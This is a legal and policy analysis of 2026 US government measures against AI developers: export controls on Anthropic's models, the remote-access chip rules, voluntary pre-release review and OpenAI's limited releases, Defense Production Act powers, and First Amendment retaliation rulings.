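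Commerce did ask for public comments on emerging technologies in 2018, and it listed AI among the candidates. But "AI" covers everything from spam filters to Mythos, and commenters eight years earlier could not have addressed what Mythos can do, which undermines any argument that the request was enough. The House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the process and, if not, why he thought he could bypass it. Unless the government has made an identification that it hasn't published, this ground looks weak.

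Section 4817 has no emergency exception that would let Commerce impose a control first and consult afterwards. Congress included that kind of exception for supply chain risks in Section 4713. A control imposed after the whole process can still be "interim", because it can fill the gap between identifying a technology and publishing the detailed rule. A defender of the letter might still argue, with some force, that an interim control makes little sense if the whole process has to come first.

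### Section 744.22 and military intelligence

Lutnick's other ground was a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b). It lets BIS require a licence for any item under the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will be put to a "military-intelligence end use" or reach a "military-intelligence end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS doesn't have to identify an emerging technology first, so this ground avoids the main problem with section 4817.

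Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for its concern. Military intelligence agencies want to break into foreign computer systems, and Mythos is good at finding ways in.

The regulation applies to particular users in particular countries, but Lutnick's requirement covered every foreign person, so a hospital in Norway needed a licence on the same terms as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown calls this use of the regulation "without precedent", and Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

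The government can cite the word "diversion" in the regulation, which allows BIS to require licences for exports to safe countries when the goods may be sent on to another. A shipment to Singapore can end up in China, so a licence requirement limited to China would be easy to avoid. Diversion is even easier with an online model, because an intelligence officer can open an account through a company in another country or disguise where he is connecting from. If Anthropic could not distinguish a Russian officer from a legitimate customer such as a Norwegian hospital, a narrower requirement might not have stopped anyone.

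That is a serious argument for covering more than the named countries, but a less convincing one for covering every country, because BIS has to find that the exports it restricts pose an unacceptable risk. Every product that a foreigner can use online carries some risk that a spy will use it. If that were enough, BIS could require licences for worldwide access to almost any useful American software, and the regulation's list of countries would have very little effect. The government would have had a stronger case if it had required licences for the named countries and ordered Anthropic to verify high-risk accounts elsewhere, although Anthropic might still have found that hard to do in a weekend.

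### Whether a model is "technology"

Both grounds also depend on what Commerce was controlling. The EAR covers commodities, software and technology. ECRA defines technology as information, such as the instructions for making a chip, that is "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item. The letter to Anthropic did not name an item that Mythos or Fable was necessary to develop, produce or use.

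There are three things about a model that Commerce might try to control, and each fits the regulations differently.

| What Commerce might control | Whom the control would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anyone who gets a copy, and foreign employees who work with them | Ordinary customers never get the weights |
| Dangerous outputs, such as instructions for an attack | Foreign users who receive them | The letter named two models, not any kind of output |
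| All use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has long said that using software remotely is not an export |

The weights are the easiest case, because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put some advanced weights on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A control on weights could still apply to an Anthropic researcher from India who works directly with them, and Rozenshtein worries that it could lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. It would not stop a customer in India from sending Fable a question, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

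He finds it arguable that dangerous outputs are technology too. Mythos might, for example, write working code that takes over a foreign user's target. The EAR already controls some tools for building and delivering malicious software, and information necessary to develop those tools would count as technology. Anthropic plainly releases an output when it sends one to a customer, so this theory avoids some of the difficulties with remote access. But it fits badly with what Lutnick wrote, because he required a licence for all requests to Fable, most of which have nothing to do with hacking. Lutnick would need to show that Anthropic's filters were so unreliable that only a complete ban could keep the dangerous outputs from foreigners, and the two sides disagreed on that factual question.

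A developer might also try the EAR's exception for published material. Harvard Law Review calls it a "plausible out" for Anthropic, since the EAR does not cover software that its maker has distributed widely. But Anthropic gave users access to Fable without distributing the model itself. It would be awkward for the company to argue both that it had published the model and that its users received only answers.

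### Whether remote access is an export

In 2009 BIS advised that a company providing computing power over the internet was not exporting anything under the EAR. In 2011 it applied similar reasoning to foreign nationals who maintain cloud systems, and in 2014 it reaffirmed its position. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company could let foreigners use software on an American server as long as they could not download it and did not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. The opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

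A Fable customer seems to fit that description, because she types a question and gets an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

The deemed export rule covers only a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and that a brief look at an item isn't necessarily one either. The rule also doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't readily read. A foreign employee in Boston can therefore use many controlled programs without her employer making a deemed export.

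Commerce's best reply is based on distillation, in which a rival laboratory sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this to Claude. If distillation can copy much of a model's ability, access to a model gives away more than access to ordinary software does. Opinions from the early days of cloud computing didn't consider that.

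Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, and the EAR still doesn't treat access to object code as a deemed export. The comparison is good but imperfect, because reverse engineering recovers how a program works, while distillation copies what a model can do, and buyers of stolen AI mostly care about what it can do. Distillation still takes a great many questions, so it could justify limits on bulk use or on accounts that seem to be collecting answers to train another model. But it does little to show that a lawyer in Canada receives controlled technology when she asks Fable to summarise a contract.

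An advisory opinion does not bind BIS forever, but companies had built a worldwide cloud business on these opinions, and a department that reverses such a position should at least say so and explain why. Lutnick did neither. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* observes that export law developed around separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas a model is a service that people can use at any time from anywhere.

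### The best case for Commerce

The government has a stronger defense of the June letter in the emergency than in the definitions. Fable had been public for three days, and Anthropic was offering it to hundreds of millions of people. A company that officials trusted had shown them a way past Fable's safeguards. The officials had asked Anthropic to act and, by their account, it had refused. Congress created interim controls so that Commerce could stop a dangerous technology from spreading while it drafted a rule.

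The lawyer could then argue that an AI model combines several things the EAR already covers. Its weights are technology, and some of its outputs may be too. If the safeguards have failed, nobody can separate the dangerous outputs from the rest. Users can also hide their nationality, so only a worldwide requirement works. The requirement was also temporary and open to exceptions. Commerce granted one within two weeks and lifted the requirement four days later.

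This defense is strongest for Mythos and for people who had access to the weights. Anthropic thought Mythos too dangerous for general release, and giving foreign employees access to the weights is close to a textbook deemed export. The defense is weakest for ordinary foreign users of Fable, who made up most of the people the letter covered. A court might uphold part of such a letter, but on the public record, the government would probably have had trouble defending all of it.

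Other laws might not have served the government better. The Treasury's sanctions power covers transactions generally, and the Treasury has already restricted some cloud services to Russia. But the underlying statute protects "informational materials", and the Treasury has no close equivalent of an is-informed letter. The government's existing order on foreign threats to information technology concerns products entering the country, so it is poorly suited to restricting the export of a model.

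Commerce could instead have added a temporary category to its control list for models with particular abilities, an option Mayer Brown suggests for the future. Other developers would then have known which abilities would subject their own models to export controls. The rule would also have applied to every company whose models had those abilities, so there would have been less reason to suspect the government of singling one out.

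### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026, five months before the letter to Anthropic, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items under the EAR. It was still pending when Commerce lifted the requirement at the end of June.

Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that Commerce did not already have this power, since Congress would not need to grant it twice. The bill is reasonable evidence of what House members believed, but weaker evidence of what the law already allowed. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt, and one chamber in 2026 can't determine what Congress meant in 2018. The advisory opinions are better evidence because they show how the agency in charge of the regulations interpreted them for years.

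If the bill became law, BIS would have power over remote access to items that the EAR controls, but it would still be unsettled whether a whole model is such an item. A worldwide requirement under the military intelligence regulation would also still face the objection about the regulation's list of countries.

### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

Commerce addressed remote access again in November, this time for chips and through a published rule that took effect on the 19th. Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips had been renting them in data centers abroad. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, called such gaps "dangerous export control loopholes" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

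An interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if the exporter knows the center will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The threshold is an aggregate processing score of 12 million, and linked data centers count together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company headquartered elsewhere still counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. The rule makes an exception for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

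The rule can also apply after the chips have arrived. Suppose the owner of a data center in Norway buys American chips for local customers and a year later signs a large contract with a Chinese AI laboratory. The chips don't move, but because their use has changed, the owner needs a licence for an in-country transfer. Owners who already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

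In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls this "a logical extension of existing controls". That description is reasonable, because the licence attaches to the chips. Whether exporting the hardware, or changing its use abroad, requires a licence depends on who would use it remotely, so BIS did not need to decide that renting computing power is itself an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule "materially narrows" the old position on remote access but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it.

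That method is hard to apply to Fable. The model runs largely on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, and when a foreigner uses a server in Virginia, no chip leaves the country and no chip abroad is put to a new use. To require a licence for that use, Commerce would have to treat the access as an export or find a release of technology. The November rule suggests that Commerce can restrict much remote access without the pending bill, provided there is hardware abroad to regulate, but it gives little support to the broader power Lutnick claimed in June.

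BIS might read its existing powers more broadly than the industry did. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule includes "significant but contestable assertions" by BIS about the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies remotely. BIS may think some of those projects already needed licences.

The rule also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights from the control list. BIS had never enforced that entry, so the immediate effect is small. But weights are the part of a model that fits export law best, and they now have no such listed control. Another letter is the obvious way for Commerce to restrict a particular developer's weights quickly. The November rule also shows how differently Commerce can act when it has time. In June, Anthropic learned of its new export restrictions from a letter that arrived on a Friday evening. The November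 rule, by contrast, named five countries with a high risk of diversion, set a numerical threshold, exempted low-risk uses and invited comments for 60 days.

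## Requests, threats and voluntary arrangements

Two weeks after Commerce sent its June letter to Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to hold back its newest model. Officials did not issue an order or cite a statute. OpenAI complied, but said publicly that it disliked the arrangement.

### Why a company agrees

Officials who make a request usually also have formal powers, so the company has to guess whether they would use them. Suppose a two-week delay would cost a developer $50 million and a forced shutdown would cost it $500 million. Refusing then makes financial sense only if the developer thinks the chance of a shutdown is below 10 per cent. Officials don't need to threaten a developer that has just watched a competitor withdraw two products.

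Officials can also get results from a formal power that a court might later rule they never had, because even a developer that wins its lawsuit probably can't recover the sales it has lost.

A few officials control many of the things an AI developer needs. Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department issues export licences and runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests new models. Pete Hegseth's Defense Department is a very large customer, and the Justice Department can open investigations. A developer that wins a dispute with the government over one model may need a government licence or contract for the next.

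A developer may also agree for reasons other than fear. It may share the officials' worry about its model, want to see what the intelligence agencies know about hackers, or hope to influence the rules that officials are still writing. Compliance alone is therefore weak evidence of coercion. Officials can also violate the First Amendment by using pressure to punish or suppress speech, but asking a developer to delay a product for security reasons doesn't obviously do that.

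### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The request to OpenAI came while the administration was setting up a voluntary system for reviewing powerful models. President Trump had planned to announce the system on 21 May with technology executives present, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text of the order. According to PBS, he told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June without a ceremony.

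The text, which the government published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to design a framework with developers. It would work in stages:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, based on a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations.
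2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Officials must agree to suitable protections for confidential information and intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

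The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although Fortune (2026) describes them as coming before "broader release". The order sets no limit on how long partners can have exclusive access, so a developer that followed every stage could wait much longer than 30 days before selling the model to the public.

The order sets no penalty for refusing. A developer doesn't have to ask whether its model is covered, and it can still decline to provide access if it does ask. The order also does not specify what happens if the government examines a model and thinks it too dangerous to release. It states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal website, argues that Trump could not lawfully have created one, because the order relies on no statute that would allow it.

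That clause gives developers limited protection. It restricts only what officials can do under that section of the order, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Commerce used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later. The order also says that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue merely because officials had made the voluntary framework compulsory in practice.

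The export letter is the best available evidence of what may happen when a developer refuses a government request. Officials say they sent it only after Anthropic declined to fix or withdraw Fable. This happened before the new framework existed, but other developers could still see that a refused request had ended in a shutdown.

Before the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of Commerce, access to major models before and after release. The order gave the NSA a central role and added joint selection of the first customers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that participants may get closer security cooperation but also face more probing questions about their training data and safety tests. It also warns that major developers could decline to take part,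 leaving gaps, and that 30 days may be too short to find every danger.

Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that by late June OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their models for review, and the White House was publicly urging Meta to do the same. Meta was free to refuse, but a company the White House has singled out by name has to consider how a refusal will look.

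### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, not because they had become stricter in general.

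Unlike either office, Lutnick could have sent OpenAI an export letter. He spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 24 June, twelve days after writing to Anthropic. According to the same report, he wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI launched the limited version on 26 June, hours before Anthropic announced the limited return of Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Anthropic was under a formal licence requirement and OpenAI was not, but that weekend both companies could offer their best models only to customers the government knew about.

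OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says OpenAI limited the release at the government's request. It wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI complied because it thought this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks" while it worked with the administration on the framework. Altman was blunter on social media, where he began his announcement with "Bad news".

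Accounts differ on who chose the first customers. Axios described them as government-approved partners, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. If OpenAI needed that approval, the arrangement amounted to a licensing system for customers rather than a courtesy to officials.

CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given it "the green light". A White House official objected to that description, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

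That is legally correct, because no statute required OpenAI to get permission. But the official also said that the June order bars mandatory licensing, when the order only declines to authorise it. And if permission played no part, it is hard to see why OpenAI held back a product that it wanted to sell and had planned to launch openly.

Critics from different political camps concluded that the system was voluntary in name only. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says it is "certain" that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that usually favours light regulation of technology, calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

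The timing supports them, and OpenAI almost certainly knew about its main competitor's shutdown. But Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the shutdown. The shutdown probably made OpenAI more afraid to refuse but wasn't the only reason it cooperated.

### How companies handled later releases

The departments finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, which companies had seen it or when it would come into use, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials briefed selected companies that week. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that companies still didn't know how long a review would take or who in government would have access to their models.

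On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next major model, Astra. "Critical" is the highest level in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused some of the work and delayed the release. A White House official said that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. OpenAI promised in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that government agencies would help to test the model.

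By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the critical level. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the model's most advanced cyber abilities restricted to a smaller group of testers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the delay and the limits on access to the company's own policy and mentions no government request.

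This closely resembles the GPT-5.6 release, which also began with a small group of customers. OpenAI may have learned to offer in advance what officials would otherwise have requested, or it may simply have followed its own policy, published in 2023, long before this administration took office. The second explanation fits the facts somewhat better, because OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the critical level and that GPT-5.6 had not. OpenAI also chose to withhold a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

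Government testing before release had therefore become fairly normal for the largest American developers by the autumn. It is less clear whether government-requested limits on releases had also become normal, because GPT-5.6 remained the only release that a company had publicly said it limited at the government's request. Officials may have made other requests in private, and outsiders cannot easily find out because the framework is unpublished.

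### What the Defense Production Act allows

In February, Hegseth explicitly threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without Anthropic's two limits. Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the military could get supplies ahead of civilian customers. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them.

The Act lets the President require a company to put a national defense contract ahead of its other work. He can also make the company accept the contract if he finds it capable of doing the work. In practice, an agency puts a priority rating on an ordinary purchase order. If a factory has promised 1,000 radios to a shipping company and the Army then places a rated order for 200, the factory must fill the Army's order first if it can't meet both deadlines. The Act protects the factory from having to pay the shipping company damages for the delay.

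The Department of War places hundreds of thousands of rated orders a year, and most are routine. A company that wilfully refuses one commits a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The government can also ask a court to order the company to comply, and the company can raise its objections then. Unlike a supply chain designation, a rated order may therefore need a judge to enforce it if the company keeps refusing.

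The Act also lets the government gather information by demanding reports, inspecting records and property, and taking sworn testimony, for example to find out whether American industry can meet the military's needs. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden used this power to direct the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

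The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Critics argued that a power to survey the defense industry didn't cover continuous safety reporting on commercial products. The government could answer that it can't plan for national defense without knowing what the most powerful models can do, but no court decided the question.

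Biden's order required companies to report their test results but did not ask them to delay a release. Trump's order of June 2026 is voluntary, but under it the government asks for access to the model itself before even trusted customers get it.

### Whether the Act could force a developer to change its terms or its model

If Hegseth had ordered Anthropic only to keep supplying Claude Gov on the existing terms, he would have had a fairly strong case. Anthropic was already providing the models, so it clearly could have continued.

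But Hegseth wanted different terms. The government could argue that the power to make a company accept a contract must include the power to set its terms, since a supplier could otherwise defeat any order by adding conditions. The Act also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defense.

The Commerce Department's regulations for rated orders let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were such terms, since they had applied to the Defense Department from the start and the terms for the public were even more restrictive. The government might have replied that the phrase refers to commercial matters such as price and delivery, not to a supplier's views about warfare. Anthropic probably had the better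 reading of the regulation as it stood, but Commerce could have amended it. Anthropic would then have had to argue from the Defense Production Act itself, which is much less specific about terms.

Forcing a developer to retrain a model would be harder still. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and a version of Claude without its trained refusals would arguably be a new product. The government's best precedent is from March 2020, when President Trump directed his health secretary to use the Act to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators, which a carmaker doesn't normally sell. But General Motors had already begun preparing to build them, so nobody tested whether the Act could make an unwilling company develop something new. A developer could also object that the government was forcing it to express something, because a model's training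 shapes what it writes.

This last difficulty would not have stopped Hegseth, because the two limits existed only in the contract and new terms could have removed them. Whether the Act could impose those terms was uncertain enough to worry both sides. No court had to decide that question, because Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk instead of using the Act. If Anthropic had given in to avoid a rated order, the Department would have had an ordinary signed contract and would never have had to defend its reading of the Act.

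### The case for dealing informally

Informal arrangements are fast. OpenAI's model went from a limited launch to a public one in 13 days, with its engineers available to answer the testers' questions. A formal rule usually takes months, and a lawsuit can take longer. If officials learn that a model can break into hospital networks, a phone call to the company that day would help more than a well-drafted rule months later.

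A voluntary arrangement also lets each side share secrets it would not want to disclose in a public rulemaking. Officials can describe what foreign hackers are trying to do, and a developer can show them an unreleased model. Keeping the test classified is easy to justify, since publishing the questions would help developers train their models to pass and might give attackers ideas.

Informal arrangements are easy to adjust. Nobody in 2023 could have written a good legal definition of a model like Mythos, and a definition written now may be out of date within a year. Officials can tailor a request to one model and drop it when the problem ends. A request also avoids a public finding that the company's product is dangerous. Such a finding did Anthropic considerable harm in its dispute with the Department of War.

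### The case against dealing informally

The GPT-5.6 release shows how little the public can learn about a request. Most of what is known comes from OpenAI's statements, unnamed sources and a White House official who denied there had been any approval. The government never published the test results, its reasons for asking or the standard the model eventually met, so Congress and other developers can't tell whether the delay prevented any harm.

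The lack of a formal decision also protects the government from lawsuits. Without a formal refusal, OpenAI would have had trouble identifying an action for a court to set aside. Customers are in an even weaker position. A security firm that was not among the trusted partners could not use GPT-5.6 for 13 days, while a competitor on the list might have had it. The firm had no published criteria to meet and nobody to ask for reconsideration.

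Officials can also use their influence for other purposes. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration that can delay a model's release can extract concessions from its developer, which might eventually include concessions about what the model may say. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model and denying it to the other. Neither offers evidence that this has happened. But it would be hard to detect under the current arrangement, and the commitments Anthropic made during its talks with Lutnick in June are still mostly unknown.

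The secrecy of the review framework probably hurts large companies least. A large developer can send engineers to Washington for two weeks to ask officials what they want, while a start-up may not know whether its model is covered. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the framework's preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the framework published.

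People mainly worried about dangerous AI also have reason to dislike voluntary arrangements, because the developers most likely to accept a request are the ones that already take safety seriously. If a reckless developer declines, officials must either find a formal power that applies or let the release go ahead.

The need for secrecy justifies only part of this. In October, the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments. Officials could publish those rules, a deadline for each review and the name of the office that decides, without revealing any test questions. They could also give the developer written reasons whenever they ask for a delay, and classify the sensitive parts. None of this would require the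 mandatory licensing system that some members of Congress want. It might take officials a few more days per model, but a developer that disagreed with a decision would know the rules and reasons behind it.

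## Free speech limits on punishing or pressuring AI companies

Officials can violate the First Amendment even when using a power they legally have. The Department of War may drop a supplier for almost any reason, but not to punish it for criticising the government. Officials may ask a company to change its conduct, but they may not threaten it to suppress somebody's speech. Lawyers call the punishment "retaliation" and the threat "coercion", and courts apply a different test to each.

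### What a company must prove to show retaliation

Judge Lin of the Northern District of California required Anthropic to establish three things:

1. It engaged in speech or other activity that the Constitution protects.
2. The government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing.
3. The protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in that response.

If the company succeeds, the government must then prove that it would have done the same thing without any wish to retaliate. Proving that it *could* lawfully have done so is not enough.

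Suppose a city cancels a cleaning contract a week after the cleaner criticizes the mayor in a newspaper, and the mayor complained about the article in emails. The cleaner has probably established all three elements. The city can still win by showing that it cancels every contract after three missed shifts and that this cleaner missed four. It loses if it shows only that the contract allowed it to cancel at any time.

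### How Lin applied the test to Anthropic

Lin protected what Anthropic said in a public argument about military AI. Dario Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies, and discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. He explained the company's position to Hegseth in person and then to the public.

Government lawyers replied in a March filing that Anthropic's refusal to lift its restrictions was "conduct, not protected speech", according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. By the summer they were arguing that the First Amendment did not protect any speech connected to contract negotiations.

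The government's March position has some outside support. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), a legal blog post, calls the company's stance principled and even noble but concludes that "the refusal itself is not speech". A vendor that silently declines a clause has made a business decision, but Anthropic also publicly explained its refusal, and the government's broader argument would leave that explanation unprotected too. Lin rejected that argument, relying on *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), where the Supreme Court treated a union's bargaining with a state over pay and benefits as speech of great public concern. By the same reasoning, a negotiation over autonomous weapons can surely raise questions of public concern.

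The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. Thirty-eight people who work in AI told the court that the measures were chilling professional debate about the technology's risks.

Lin relied on several kinds of evidence about motive. Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. Hegseth's post complained of "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and both men accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been polite and the company had offered to help the Department change suppliers. She also thought that announcing the penalty on social media before anyone had begun the formal process made little sense except to make a public example of Anthropic.

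Emil Michael's risk memorandum is better evidence than the posts because it was the official justification, while politicians often exaggerate in public. In it, Michael came close to admitting that speech was a motive. He cited public statements by Amodei and others at Anthropic as reasons for distrust, and wrote that the risk had grown as the company became hostile "through the press".

Roger Parloff, who followed the July hearing live, reports in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that the government's lawyer, James Harlow, countered that officials may treat speech as evidence of intent. That is generally correct. For example, if a security guard announces that he plans to leave the gates open, his employer can take away his keys. But Amodei had announced which contract terms his company would accept, and nothing he said suggested that it would tamper with a military system.

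### Would the government have acted anyway?

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without commenting publicly. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the Department had taken no action against the company until it refused the term.

Lin rejected this for two main reasons. One was based on a summer filing in which the government said the Department feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that accepting the term would not have spared Anthropic the penalties.

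That inference is debatable. A customer can worry about a supplier that signs and still not blacklist it. According to Anthropic's D.C. Circuit brief, government lawyers told Lin in March that the measures "would not have occurred" if the company had agreed to the term. In his ultimatum of 24 February, Hegseth also demanded a signature and said nothing about keeping quiet. Still, the government had the burden of proof, and its March account is hard to reconcile with its later one.

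Lin's other reason is more persuasive. The Department had worked with Anthropic under the same two limits for two years without any sign of distrust, and nobody in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute had reached the newspapers. The government replied that a department bent on punishing speech would not have kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements. Lin thought officials had been bargaining by email while planning a public punishment, and she found it plausible that they would have quietly made a deal once they had punished the company.

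The breadth of the measures also counts against the government, because a dispute over one department's contract doesn't explain a ban at every agency or on contractors' private dealings.

### The more lenient test for contractors

The government also asked Lin to use *Pickering* balancing, the test for speech by public employees. In the original case, an Illinois school board fired a teacher, Marvin Pickering, for writing to a newspaper about how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court ruled for him. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court extended the test to independent contractors. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and often criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract.

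Under *Pickering*, the contractor must show that it spoke on a matter of public concern and that the speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the government's action. As under the ordinary test, the government can then win by proving that it would have acted anyway. But even if it acted because of the speech, it can win by showing that its legitimate administrative interests outweigh the contractor's right to speak. For example, a health department could probably drop a publicity firm whose director tells reporters that the department's vaccines don't work.

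Lin held that *Pickering* did not apply because the government had gone well beyond managing a contract. The hearing helped Anthropic on this point. According to Parloff, Harlow insisted that *Pickering* still applies when the government ends a contract partly to send a message to its other contractors, but he accepted that warning others not to do business with a company looks more like regulation. He also objected to Lin's word "sovereign" because everything a government does is sovereign in some sense. He thought the question should be whether the government was regulating.

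A lot depends on whether a court considers the measures together. Taken alone, the formal designation under Section 3252 looks rather like a purchasing decision, so *Pickering* might well govern it. Harlow argued that a court should analyse the President's and the Secretary's actions separately because they have different powers. He also said that the ban on contractors' private dealings was no longer part of the case. Lin considered all three measures together, which seems reasonable because Hegseth ordered the designation and the ban in the same post. Her alternative ruling is important because a higher court could disagree with that approach.

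She found that Anthropic would win even under *Pickering*. The government's interest was national security, and it argued that it had lost trust in the company. Harlow compared a model with a rifle, which the Department can take apart to check. It can't inspect a model that way, and each new version gives the developer another chance to add a hidden restriction, so the Department must be able to trust its AI suppliers more than its other suppliers.

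Lin accepted that national security deserves deference but thought the measures went far beyond what such a hypothetical risk could justify. She again cited the talks about Mythos as a sign that the distrust was not genuine.

A trust argument must rest on something other than criticism. Otherwise, officials could punish any critic by saying they no longer trusted him. Lin asked Harlow whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President. He said *Pickering* would apply, but would not say whether ending the contract for that reason would violate the First Amendment. In Anthropic's case, the government had other grounds, including the refused contract term and an executive's question about a military operation. Lin considered these too weak to justify the government's actions. She did not decide Anthropic's further claims that the government had discriminated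 against its viewpoint and punished it for petitioning the government.

### Why the D.C. Circuit rejected the speech claim

The D.C. Circuit used a similar three-part test in September and ruled for the government. Judges Katsas and Rao agreed that the Constitution "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy and that the company's exclusion was a materially adverse action, but they could "discern no causal connection between the two". Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, reprints much of the majority's reasoning in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

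They relied on the order of events. Anthropic had advocated for restrictions since its founding, but throughout 2024 and 2025 the Department took no action against it and wanted to expand the relationship. Amodei's January essay did not end the negotiations either. The Department acted only after Anthropic refused its final demand.

The majority concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual", despite Hegseth's post. They wrote that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether federal action is lawful, and that the post in any case addressed the contract dispute. In it, Hegseth had called Anthropic's behaviour a case study in how not to do business with the Pentagon and repeated his demand for access for every lawful purpose.

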